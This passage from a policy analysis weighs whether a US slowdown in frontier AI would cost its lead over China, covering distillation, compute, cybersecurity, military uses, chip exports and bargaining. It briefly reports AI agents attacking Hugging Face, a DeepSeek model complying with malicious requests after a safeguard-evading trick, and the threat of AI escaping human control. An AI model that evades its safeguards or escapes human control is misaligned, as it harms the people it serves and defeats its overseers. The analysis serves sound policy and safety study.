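A separate calculation from IFP's figures gives a similar number. Without distillation, the leading Chinese developers would reach the level of the halted American models about 13 months after the Americans did. But they would keep what they have already gained, and if they continued from their present position at the same speed, they would need only 6.5 months. A year is therefore near the favourable end of the range for the United States. The old American models would also stay on sale during a halt, so Chinese developers could keep distilling them until their own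 models were nearly as good. They would lose that help only when they tried to go further.

How long China would take to catch up matters because Amodei, whom Qian quotes, accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks a domestic slowdown can gain at most a year or so, unless China chooses to regulate its own companies. An international agreement might gain years or even decades.

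### ChinaTalk's two scenarios

A ChinaTalk article examines policies milder than a complete halt. Its first scenario covers what it calls material restrictions, such as limits on compute or on the use of AI to automate research. The article concludes that the United States would lose a substantial part of its lead but probably not all of it. Chinese developers would have fewer American advances to build on, and American companies could give up a large share of their chips and lose less ground than one might expect.

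This agrees with the arithmetic above for moderate cuts. If the true lead is nine months, counting unreleased models, halving research compute would leave almost six months and quartering it would leave two or three. The conclusion does not hold for cuts as deep as those in the AI Futures Project's full design, under which American developers would keep their lead only if China also slowed down a lot.

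In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies develop models as fast as before but test them for longer before release. The article predicts that this would preserve the true gap and possibly widen it. Suppose companies kept each model private for an extra six months. If the delay didn't slow Chinese developers, the best public American model would be only about one month ahead of China's, but the best private one would still be nine months ahead. If the delay instead set China back six months, the public lead would return to seven months and the private lead would grow to about 15.

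Release delays would therefore do the least damage to the US lead of these policies, though they would not slow capability progress. The companies would lose some revenue, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. A government could also combine release delays with material restrictions, using longer delays to recover some of the lead lost to the restrictions.

### Could China make progress without following?

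All the favourable estimates depend on drafting. If it matters less than people think, China would slow down less and the United States would be closer to the top row of the first table. Moonshot AI credits the improvements in Kimi K3 to changes in the model's architecture and denies that distillation explains them, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The company has an incentive to say so, since American developers accuse it of copying their models.

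But Chinese labs could still benefit a great deal from following American successes, even if distillation matters little. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with few published details to work from. Knowing that a method works may persuade other labs to put effort into it. An American slowdown would give Chinese labs fewer successes of this kind to follow.

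The greater danger for the United States is that China could find new methods by itself. AI Under Heaven credits Chinese labs with world-leading work on efficiency, including DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, but argues that even this work has mostly served to build Chinese versions of American products. A source told the newsletter that DeepSeek might have been working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. This suggests that China has depended on the United States for direction as well as data. A long slowdown could weaken this dependence, because Chinese companies with nothing left to copy would have a stronger reason to invest in original research.

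China could also concentrate its chips in fewer projects. The AI Futures Project warned in an older analysis that China could catch up if it did this more than the United States did, because AI ability depends on the compute in a single project. Based on the Federal Reserve's estimate of China's national share, a single project with all of China's high-end chips would have had nearly as much compute as Google. The arithmetic above, which depends on a 16-to-one ratio between leading developers, would then no longer apply. Pooling the chips would be hard, because they belong to competing companies and some are abroad.

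American restrictions are already slowing Chinese developers. Zhipu expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but a source said the new rule on rented chips could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Tencent's president has also warned of slower training, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Smaller labs are in more danger because they make no profit and need new models to attract investment. The United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down while these restrictions were working, but the biggest Chinese companies have large chip stockpiles that will reduce the effect, and Huawei's chips may partly make up the shortfall by 2027.

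Kyle Chan, whom Lin quotes, expects the loss of distillation to affect intermediate updates first, and the loss of rented chips to affect the large training runs behind flagship models. An American slowdown that left Chinese companies short of new American outputs would delay the next updates of their existing models, but a company with enough chips could still train a larger model from scratch.

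### Speeding up again

The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States speed up again if China were about to become dominant. The compute floors would make this possible, because the chips would still be in American data centres serving customers. But the government would have to notice the danger in time, which could be hard because a Chinese developer about to overtake might stop publishing its best results. American companies would then need to take capacity back from paying customers and complete new training runs. If a cut takes months to affect the lead, reversing it probably would too.

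If the United States uses months of its lead early, it also won't have them later, when AI systems may be more dangerous and extra time more useful. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now. Some think it would clearly be good, while others expect little or no benefit, but all support a moderate trial so that the government can learn how to do it. They are confident that aggressive measures should start when AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

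AI-assisted research could make a delay set a company back further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pace doubled, based partly on benchmark scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If a company progressing 1.9 times as fast as before worked at half speed for a year, it would lose about 11 months of progress at the old pace, up from six. The loss could also compound, because a delayed model cannot help to build its successor.

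Whether the United States would lose its lead faster depends on how much Chinese developers have sped up too. If they have had no similar speed-up, American developers at half of their new speed would be moving almost as fast as before, and a seven-month lead would shrink by less than a month in a year. If China has sped up just as much, the lead would disappear much sooner than in the first table. METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings do not show which case is closer to the truth. According to the Hindustan Times article, some researchers at Chinese labs suspect that recursive self-improvement will require sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will lack.

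METR's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much limits on AI-assisted research would slow a company down. If AI provides 80% of the speed-up, Anthropic without any AI help would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9 times. A total ban would cut its current speed by a little more than a third, or by more if AI was already helping before October 2025. The nine-month rule would probably have a smaller effect today because older models are useful too, but the slowdown would grow as new models became better researchers.

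These numbers deserve some caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic staff using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, far more than the measured improvement in the models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which the real tasks AI could complete were much shorter than forecasts had suggested. If he is right, an American slowdown would give up less useful progress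 than the benchmark scores imply.

### Racing with weak security

The United States could lose its lead even if it went at full speed. The AI Futures Project argues that China might steal superhuman AI soon after American companies raced to build it, since those companies cannot yet protect their models against a determined state. If China stole the newest model, the lead in models would shrink to almost nothing, whether it had been seven months or 13. The group therefore thinks that slowing capabilities while improving security as fast as possible could leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered most.

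Alexander makes a related argument about ordinary safety rules. California's safety law SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and supporters of AI safety also want chips to carry tags that show governments where the chips are. Those tags would help enforce a future pause and make it harder to smuggle chips to China. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's own policy also plans for better security as progress speeds up, with models made harder to steal by the time AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

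The case for slowing down to prevent theft depends on companies using the time to improve security. A compute floor would not by itself make a data centre harder to break into, and China could still steal a model during a slowdown. The United States would then lose the rest of its model lead as well as the progress it had given up. If security did improve, the months American developers gave up would have to be weighed against the months China would otherwise have gained through theft.

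## What would a smaller lead cost the United States?

How much a smaller lead would hurt the United States depends mostly on how quickly a country can turn better models into power, and on whether a lead grows or shrinks by itself. A lead of a few months can already matter a lot in hacking, but it matters less in weapons and manufacturing, because armies and factories change slowly. The people who expect the most harm think AI research will speed itself up until a small lead becomes permanent.

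### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead big enough to let its owner dominate the world. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a version in which the leader can get its way in every area of power and can also keep that position indefinitely. If such an advantage is within reach, giving up even a few months could be disastrous for the United States, because China might get it first.

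Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for this view in 2024. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. If progress became fast enough, AI could go from roughly matching people to far surpassing them in a few months.

In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz points out that this argument depends on four claims: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States can get it soon, that American dominance would be good, and that racing is still the best choice after China reacts. Supporters usually defend only the last claim and assume the others. Mateusz doubts that the United States could get such an advantage soon, because even a much stronger country often can't impose its will. The United States failed to do so in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and its advantage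 over China is far smaller.

### Can a lead of months become permanent?

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for self-improving AI:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the AI's ability, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, growth is faster than exponential and, in the equation, A reaches infinity at a definite date.

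The value of r determines what happens to a lead. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, its AI is currently twice as capable, and the follower repeats the leader's path exactly. The equation then gives these ratios between the leader's ability and the follower's:

| Growth | Now | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount every month (r = 0) | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Exponential (r = 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
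| Faster than exponential (r = 2) | 2 | 2.75 | 8 |

The follower stays seven months behind in every row, so a measure like Epoch AI's would show no change. With r = 2, however, the same seven months become a very large difference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about countries' economies. If a slowdown had cut the gap to three months, the ratio one month before the equation reached infinity would be four instead of eight.

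Nobody expects real systems to reach infinity, and Ord argues that even approaching it is harder than economists' models suggest, because the time needed to build each new generation of AI would have to fall towards zero. But growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, and the leader would still pull away.

So far there is evidence of faster research, but not of research that keeps accelerating by itself. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled fits any row of the table. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in human labour or training compute. This requires better algorithms to strongly improve the particular abilities that AI needs to find still better ones.

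In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson instead expect diminishing returns, with chips, factories and electricity limiting progress. They think a rival would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves.

The table also assumes that the follower copies nothing. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the discussion forum LessWrong argues that leaks would stop once AI systems replaced the human researchers who might talk or spy. That could make a lead last much longer than it would today. But China could still steal a finished model unless security also improved.

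### What Claude Mythos Preview showed

The most concrete evidence of how a few months' lead can help comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security flaws in a month as in an average month of 2025.

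Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. It quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while its rival had brought out a Gatling gun. A research centre at JPMorganChase (2026) also thinks that abilities like these could widen differences between countries overnight.

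Anthropic was describing its own product, and the outside evidence is more mixed. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public information and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but it was less clear how much Mythos helped people find them. The period of restricted access was also short. Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, with safeguards, on June 9.

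If China were four months behind instead of seven, defenders would have three fewer months to find and repair flaws before Chinese hackers had an equally good model. The lost time would matter most for systems that take a few months to fix. It would hardly matter for a browser that updates itself within days, or for old industrial equipment that nobody will update for years. Any repairs they made would remain useful after the lead ended.

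A smaller US lead might also help attackers other than China. Anthropic notes that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones. When such a model catches up with US models, criminals and smaller states can use its capabilities too.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two possible outcomes in 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, so China cannot match that year's breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. The world economy runs on American AI, democracies set the rules for the technology, and the size of the lead deters aggression. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the gap by putting AI to use faster, sells cheap models to poorer countries, and uses AI to break into infrastructure around the world.

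Today's lead of six to nine months is closer to the bad scenario than to the good one, so on Anthropic's view the United States would mainly lose its chance of a much larger lead if it slowed down. Anthropic wants to create that lead by stopping chip smuggling, the rental of foreign data centres and distillation. The government could stop all three during a slowdown. Amodei called for a slowdown four months after the paper appeared, and he says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead.

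Anthropic also fears that AI will let authoritarian governments repress people without large numbers of willing police and officials. That is a serious danger, but an American lead would do little to prevent it inside China, because models several months behind the best could probably do much of the surveillance and censorship.

### Turning better models into military power

Amodei warns that a China with better AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic says the Chinese military is already using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that armed forces could deploy a new model's abilities within weeks.

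Bauschard replies that someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to the battlefield. He asks, "lead in what?" A lead matters if it gives a country a specific ability that works outside benchmarks, defeats the other side's countermeasures and lasts beyond the next model release. A lead of a few months could be important if both countries already had large drone fleets and one received much better software, but it would matter little if one country still had to build the drones.

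The most extreme military use of an AI lead would be to disarm a nuclear rival. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost, more than physical impossibility, currently prevents such an attack. The attacker would have to track submarines and mobile launchers, destroy missile silos and shoot down any missiles that survived. AI could make satellites, underwater drones and interceptors cheap enough to build in huge numbers, while a country with weaker AI would still pay the old prices.

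In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, so defence is a losing strategy. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor cost about as much as the missile.

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* raises a further objection. If AI made a first strike 95% effective, the remaining 5% of the Chinese or Russian arsenal could still do unacceptable damage to the United States. Few leaders would take that risk without near-certainty, which AI cannot give them. Even if Pimpale is right, the programme would take years, so losing a few months of model lead now would have little effect on it, though losing a lead that would otherwise have grown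 into years could have a large effect.

### Why the lead may be worth less

Arbel and Tokson think the word "race" is misleading because AI competition has no finish line. Anthropic agrees, and describes the competition as an ongoing contest for advantage. Arbel and Tokson add that the United States could win for good only by conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They think an American lead is worth having, but no different in kind from a lead in any other competitive industry.

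They also argue that leaders help their rivals catch up, as OpenAI did when its first reasoning model showed competitors that the approach worked. Some technologies, including stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have stayed exclusive for decades because they depend on factories and know-how that outsiders cannot easily copy. By this reasoning, the American lead in chips should last longer than the lead in models, and a frontier-only slowdown does not apply to chips.

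The economic value of a few months' lead is also doubtful. Arbel and Tokson note that AI products have few network effects (they gain little from having many users), so customers can switch when a better or cheaper model appears. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether a country could instead pull ahead through ever-faster growth. It concludes that an America with 25% of the world economy could not outgrow a trading bloc of all other countries if everyone got the technology at the same time. A country that led in AI could outgrow the rest, but only if it tried hard.

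In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a senior defence official under President Joe Biden, predicts that neither country will win outright. He expects an "asymmetric" balance, with the United States leading in the most advanced models and services, and China leading in spreading cheaper models around the world and building AI into machines and factories. He also says the best American and Chinese models already differ little in everyday work such as translation, summaries and routine code. Each month of lead is therefore worth less in ordinary business than in hacking or AI research, where the hardest tasks matter most.

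### Why a frontier-only limit can look like the worst option

A frontier-only limit looks worst to someone who thinks the best models are America's main advantage and that China is better at putting AI to use. Anthropic comes close to this position. It considers model intelligence more important than adoption, global sales and political stability, but warns that faster adoption could let China make up for having less intelligent models.

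If China uses AI more widely than the United States, a smaller American lead in ability could put China ahead overall. Suppose a country's benefit from AI is the ability of its models multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them. If American models are twice as capable as Chinese ones, but 30% of the American economy uses AI against 50% in China, the United States is ahead by 60 to 50. If a slowdown reduced the American advantage in ability to 1.5 times, China would be ahead by 50 to 45, even though its models would still be less capable.

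In this invented example, the United States could regain first place by raising adoption from 30% to 34%, which a frontier-only limit would still allow. The Lowy Institute quotes a sceptic of decisive strategic advantage who recommends much the same policy. He wants the United States to build more power plants, revive manufacturing and help companies use AI, because China might otherwise do better once compute stops being the main constraint.

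China's strength in deployment rests partly on plans. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that Beijing wants AI in 70% of industry within four or five years, and in 90% within nine or ten. A factory that meets these targets only on paper may gain very little. If China did meet them in practice, a gap of a few months between models would probably matter less than a gap of several years in adoption.

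### The risk of losing control

A lead is useful only if the leader controls its own AI, because it makes little difference which country builds an AI that nobody can control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research, diverts money from it and encourages secrecy. Officials who fear defeat may also accept dangers they would otherwise refuse.

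Bauschard accuses Amodei of treating AI that might escape human control as an obedient tool of the Chinese state when he discusses China. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that China could dominate democracies if it avoided that.

Someone who thinks losing control of AI would be at least as bad as Chinese domination should favour a slowdown if it reduces the first risk by more than it increases the second. For example, a slowdown would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing control by five percentage points and raised the chance of Chinese domination by three. Nobody can estimate either number with much confidence. The calculation also has to include the risk from Chinese AI, because a slowdown would achieve little if a less careful Chinese developer built the same dangerous system a few months later.

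Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers are less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But those tests measure how easily people can misuse a model, which is a separate problem from controlling it. Graylin says China regulates AI more strictly than the United States or Europe, and that its internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release. Those checks cover propaganda as well as safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on American models.

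A lead can give the United States time for caution. Aschenbrenner wanted the country to get well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. A slowdown now would leave it with less of a lead to use then. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan relies on a government that cares about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Anthropic is concerned that a very close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper testing, so a smaller lead could make later caution harder.

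### The risk of provoking China

A very large lead would be dangerous in another way. Patell and Guest argue that fear of a decisive American advantage might lead China to attack, even if no such advantage was possible. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* suggests that China could use limited strikes or cyberattacks on data centres and chip factories. Bauschard cites a warning that China might move against Taiwan. Pimpale adds that such action would work only before the leader had trained sufficiently capable AI, so as the American lead grew, Beijing might think it was running out of time to act.

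The size of the gap matters more than who reaches a milestone first. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that advanced AI might overwhelm a country with today's technology but not one only slightly behind. If so, a lead of a few months gives China little reason to attack and the United States little chance of dominance. A lead large enough for dominance would also risk war.

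Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Chinese leaders might take a similar risk if they could see American AI rapidly improving itself.

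Patell and Guest propose that the United States keep its lead but show that it would never use AI to threaten another country's survival. Such a promise is hard to believe because breaking it could bring enormous gains, and a future president might not share the goals of the one who made it. The promise could still help if China was unsure whether American dominance was possible or intended, since Beijing would then need less reassurance.

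A slowdown that China could observe might reassure Beijing more than a promise would, because the slowdown would limit what the United States could do. Release delays could have the opposite effect, because Beijing would have to guess how far ahead the unreleased American models were.

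## What bargaining power does the lead give Washington, and does slowing down spend it?

Washington can bargain with its control of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, access to American computing power and models, and the threat to keep racing. A frontier-only slowdown would partly weaken that threat but leave the chip controls in place. The controls probably give Washington more leverage, though in December 2025 it agreed to relax them in exchange for money without asking for restraint. China can also respond to the controls by withholding minerals that American industry needs.

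### Chips and the equipment to make them

Washington could offer China licences for better chips, memory or manufacturing equipment. It could also threaten to stop the exports it still allows. These include some equipment and some advanced chips under licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

US controls on memory sales to China show how much this leverage may be worth. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market, and Washington tightened its controls in December 2024. Chinese chipmakers have since turned to the grey market, where they often pay several times the price charged abroad, according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*. The shortage helped push up the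 price of Huawei's upcoming 950DT chip by 20% to 50% in less than two months.

Chinese companies would clearly value a legal supply of memory. But memory is also what China most needs to make its own AI chips, so trading it away would help China escape the export controls.

Smuggling weakens this leverage because a buyer who can get chips illegally has less reason to make concessions for legal ones. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told senators in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Washington also needs South Korea's cooperation to keep the memory controls effective.

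### Access to American computing power and models

The November 2026 rule on rented chips gave Washington something new to trade. Its licence requirement starts at the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule is interim and open to public comment until January 19, 2027, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Washington could therefore offer to soften it without abandoning a settled policy.

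The new rule's legal basis is uncertain, however. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it backed a bill to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, a sign of disagreement inside the government. If Beijing expects a court to strike the rule down, it has little reason to make concessions to get it withdrawn.

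Access to models is probably worth less in a negotiation. Washington could offer Chinese organisations early use of a model like Claude Mythos Preview to repair their software, or press American companies to block more Chinese users. But Chinese developers already get some of the benefits of access through proxy accounts and distillation, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

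### The threat to keep racing

Washington could also tell Beijing that American developers will continue at full speed unless China accepts limits. This threat works only if Beijing believes that the United States would continue without a deal and would stop with one. Because Trump opposes a slowdown, Beijing can easily believe that the United States would continue but would find it hard to believe that it would stop.

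China must also fear American progress enough to make concessions to stop it. President Xi Jinping told Trump on November 19, 2026, that their countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. This is a general statement, not an offer. Carrying out a threat to race harder would also endanger Americans if Amodei is right about the danger of losing control.

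### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China and that the United States would receive 25%. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but many of the largest AI supercomputers still used it. The approval did not cover the newer Blackwell chips or the upcoming Rubin generation, according to Fortune (2025). The Biden administration had heavily restricted such sales, fearing that the Chinese military would use the chips, according to DW.

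The formal terms followed on January 15, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for these chips. It now judges each application separately if the exporter meets certain conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
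- The exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries.
- An independent American laboratory must test chips from each shipment in the United States before they leave.

Washington collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. Routing them through the United States makes the charge a tax on imports, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a president's power to impose import licence fees on national security grounds.

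Trump said that the sales would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang and other business figures close to Trump make the more strategic argument that good American chips would weaken China's incentive to build its own. Officials also had to consider that tougher controls might provoke Beijing into cutting off more minerals, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026). Huang, whose company stands to profit if Congress agrees with him, repeated his case to Congress in December 2026, arguing that a complete ban would speed up Chinese chip-making, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

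Critics reply that Washington was selling its compute lead. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) estimates that the 50% limit could allow up to two million H200s.

Two million H200s would have increased China's compute by about 71% on ChinaTalk's estimate or 43% on IFP's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, IFP estimates 4.6 million, and an H200 has about the same peak processing power as an H100. At roughly 3.25 months per doubling of compute, the sales would have shortened the US lead by 1.7 to 2.5 months, assuming that Chinese companies divided the new chips as they divide their present ones. Halving American research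 compute would shorten the lead by about three months.

Washington was thus prepared to risk nearly as much of its lead for revenue and market share as it would lose in a serious slowdown. None of the conditions requires China to limit training, test its models or accept inspections.

The condition on American supply addresses a different worry. IFP counts sales to China as a diversion if they delay American orders or use factory capacity that could make comparable or better chips for American customers. CSIS's *Export Controls* responds that Nvidia can make both the H200 and the Rubin chips because they use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory. Even if this is right and Americans would not get fewer of the newest chips, China would still get more compute.

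### How Beijing responded to the sales

Beijing mostly declined the offer. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any. Buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to a Reuters source cited in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The American licences were generous, covering nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December and May, according to congressional data in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

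Some chips did reach China later. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended on October 25, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these products to China, but did not explain why.

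Beijing wanted its technology companies to buy Chinese processors. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, it also reportedly worried that the H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through American territory for Washington to collect its share. The 25% charge may therefore have made the chips harder to sell by adding to Beijing's security concerns as well as to the price.

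The results so far don't support either side well. China did not become dependent on the H200, but Chinese compute did not jump as much as critics had feared. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei hoped to make 750,000 units of its main AI chip in all of 2026, and the number of chips left in Hong Kong was not far below that. A government that leaves so many chips in a warehouse would probably not have accepted limits on its AI development to get them. Chinese companies wanted the chips enough to order more than two million, but Beijing decides what China would concede.

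Beijing has been much less relaxed about new restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that stopping the "spiral of additional export controls" is very important for China. An American promise not to tighten controls further might therefore be worth more in a negotiation than another offer of older chips.

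### Capping China's total compute instead

Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that the Trump administration wants to sell chips, and propose limiting how much the sales add to China's total. They put the current American advantage at between nine to one and 12 to one, and would allow exports as long as it stayed at around eight or nine to one. They would also sell China only chips about as good as those it can already mass-produce. An H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, which they describe as China's best chip.

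John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter limit that would permit exports only while American data centres have at least ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones.

Unlike the 50% rule, both proposals would account for chips that China makes, smuggles or already owns. If Huawei produced more, Nvidia would be allowed to sell less. But Washington controls only the exports, so if Chinese production alone pushed the ratio below the limit, stopping sales would not restore it.

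Measurement is a more immediate problem. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100 equivalents for China's compute. If the American total were 28 million, the ratio of American to Chinese compute could be anywhere between about 6:1 and 16:1, and officials could not tell whether Moolenaar's limit allowed any sales at all. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 chips (the administration) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The effects of a mistaken sale would also last, because chips work for several years.

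Phillips-Robins and Tan designed their ratio to balance security against sales. Washington could also use it to negotiate restraint from China, for example by allowing a slightly smaller American advantage for as long as China kept to an agreed training limit.

### Rare earths and the truce of October 2025

China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of several minerals that American factories need. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, but only 36% of mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use these and similar materials in semiconductors, satellites and weapons.

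Beijing used this power in stages. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move widely seen as a response to Biden's expanded chip controls. It added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump's global tariffs, and widened them in October.

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of that month. China paused its latest rare earth controls for a year, and the United States cut one set of tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% to 10%, according to Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*. The two leaders left China's access to Nvidia chips unresolved. Two weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Washington has therefore already shown that it will suspend export controls while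 it seeks calmer trade relations.

The truce limits how hard Washington can push on AI. If it threatened new chip controls to force China into a slowdown, Beijing could threaten to stop shipments of gallium. But a renewed trade war would also hurt China, and in November 2026 Beijing held back. Its Commerce Ministry protested that the rule on rented chips broke understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures, but days later it extended its suspension of the minerals ban to January 27, 2027. The wider truce expires on January 10.

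China can still use its mineral exports as leverage. The extended suspension of its export ban leaves in place the general licensing requirements and a ban on sales to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Rare earth shipments also remain far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

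### What slowing down first would give away

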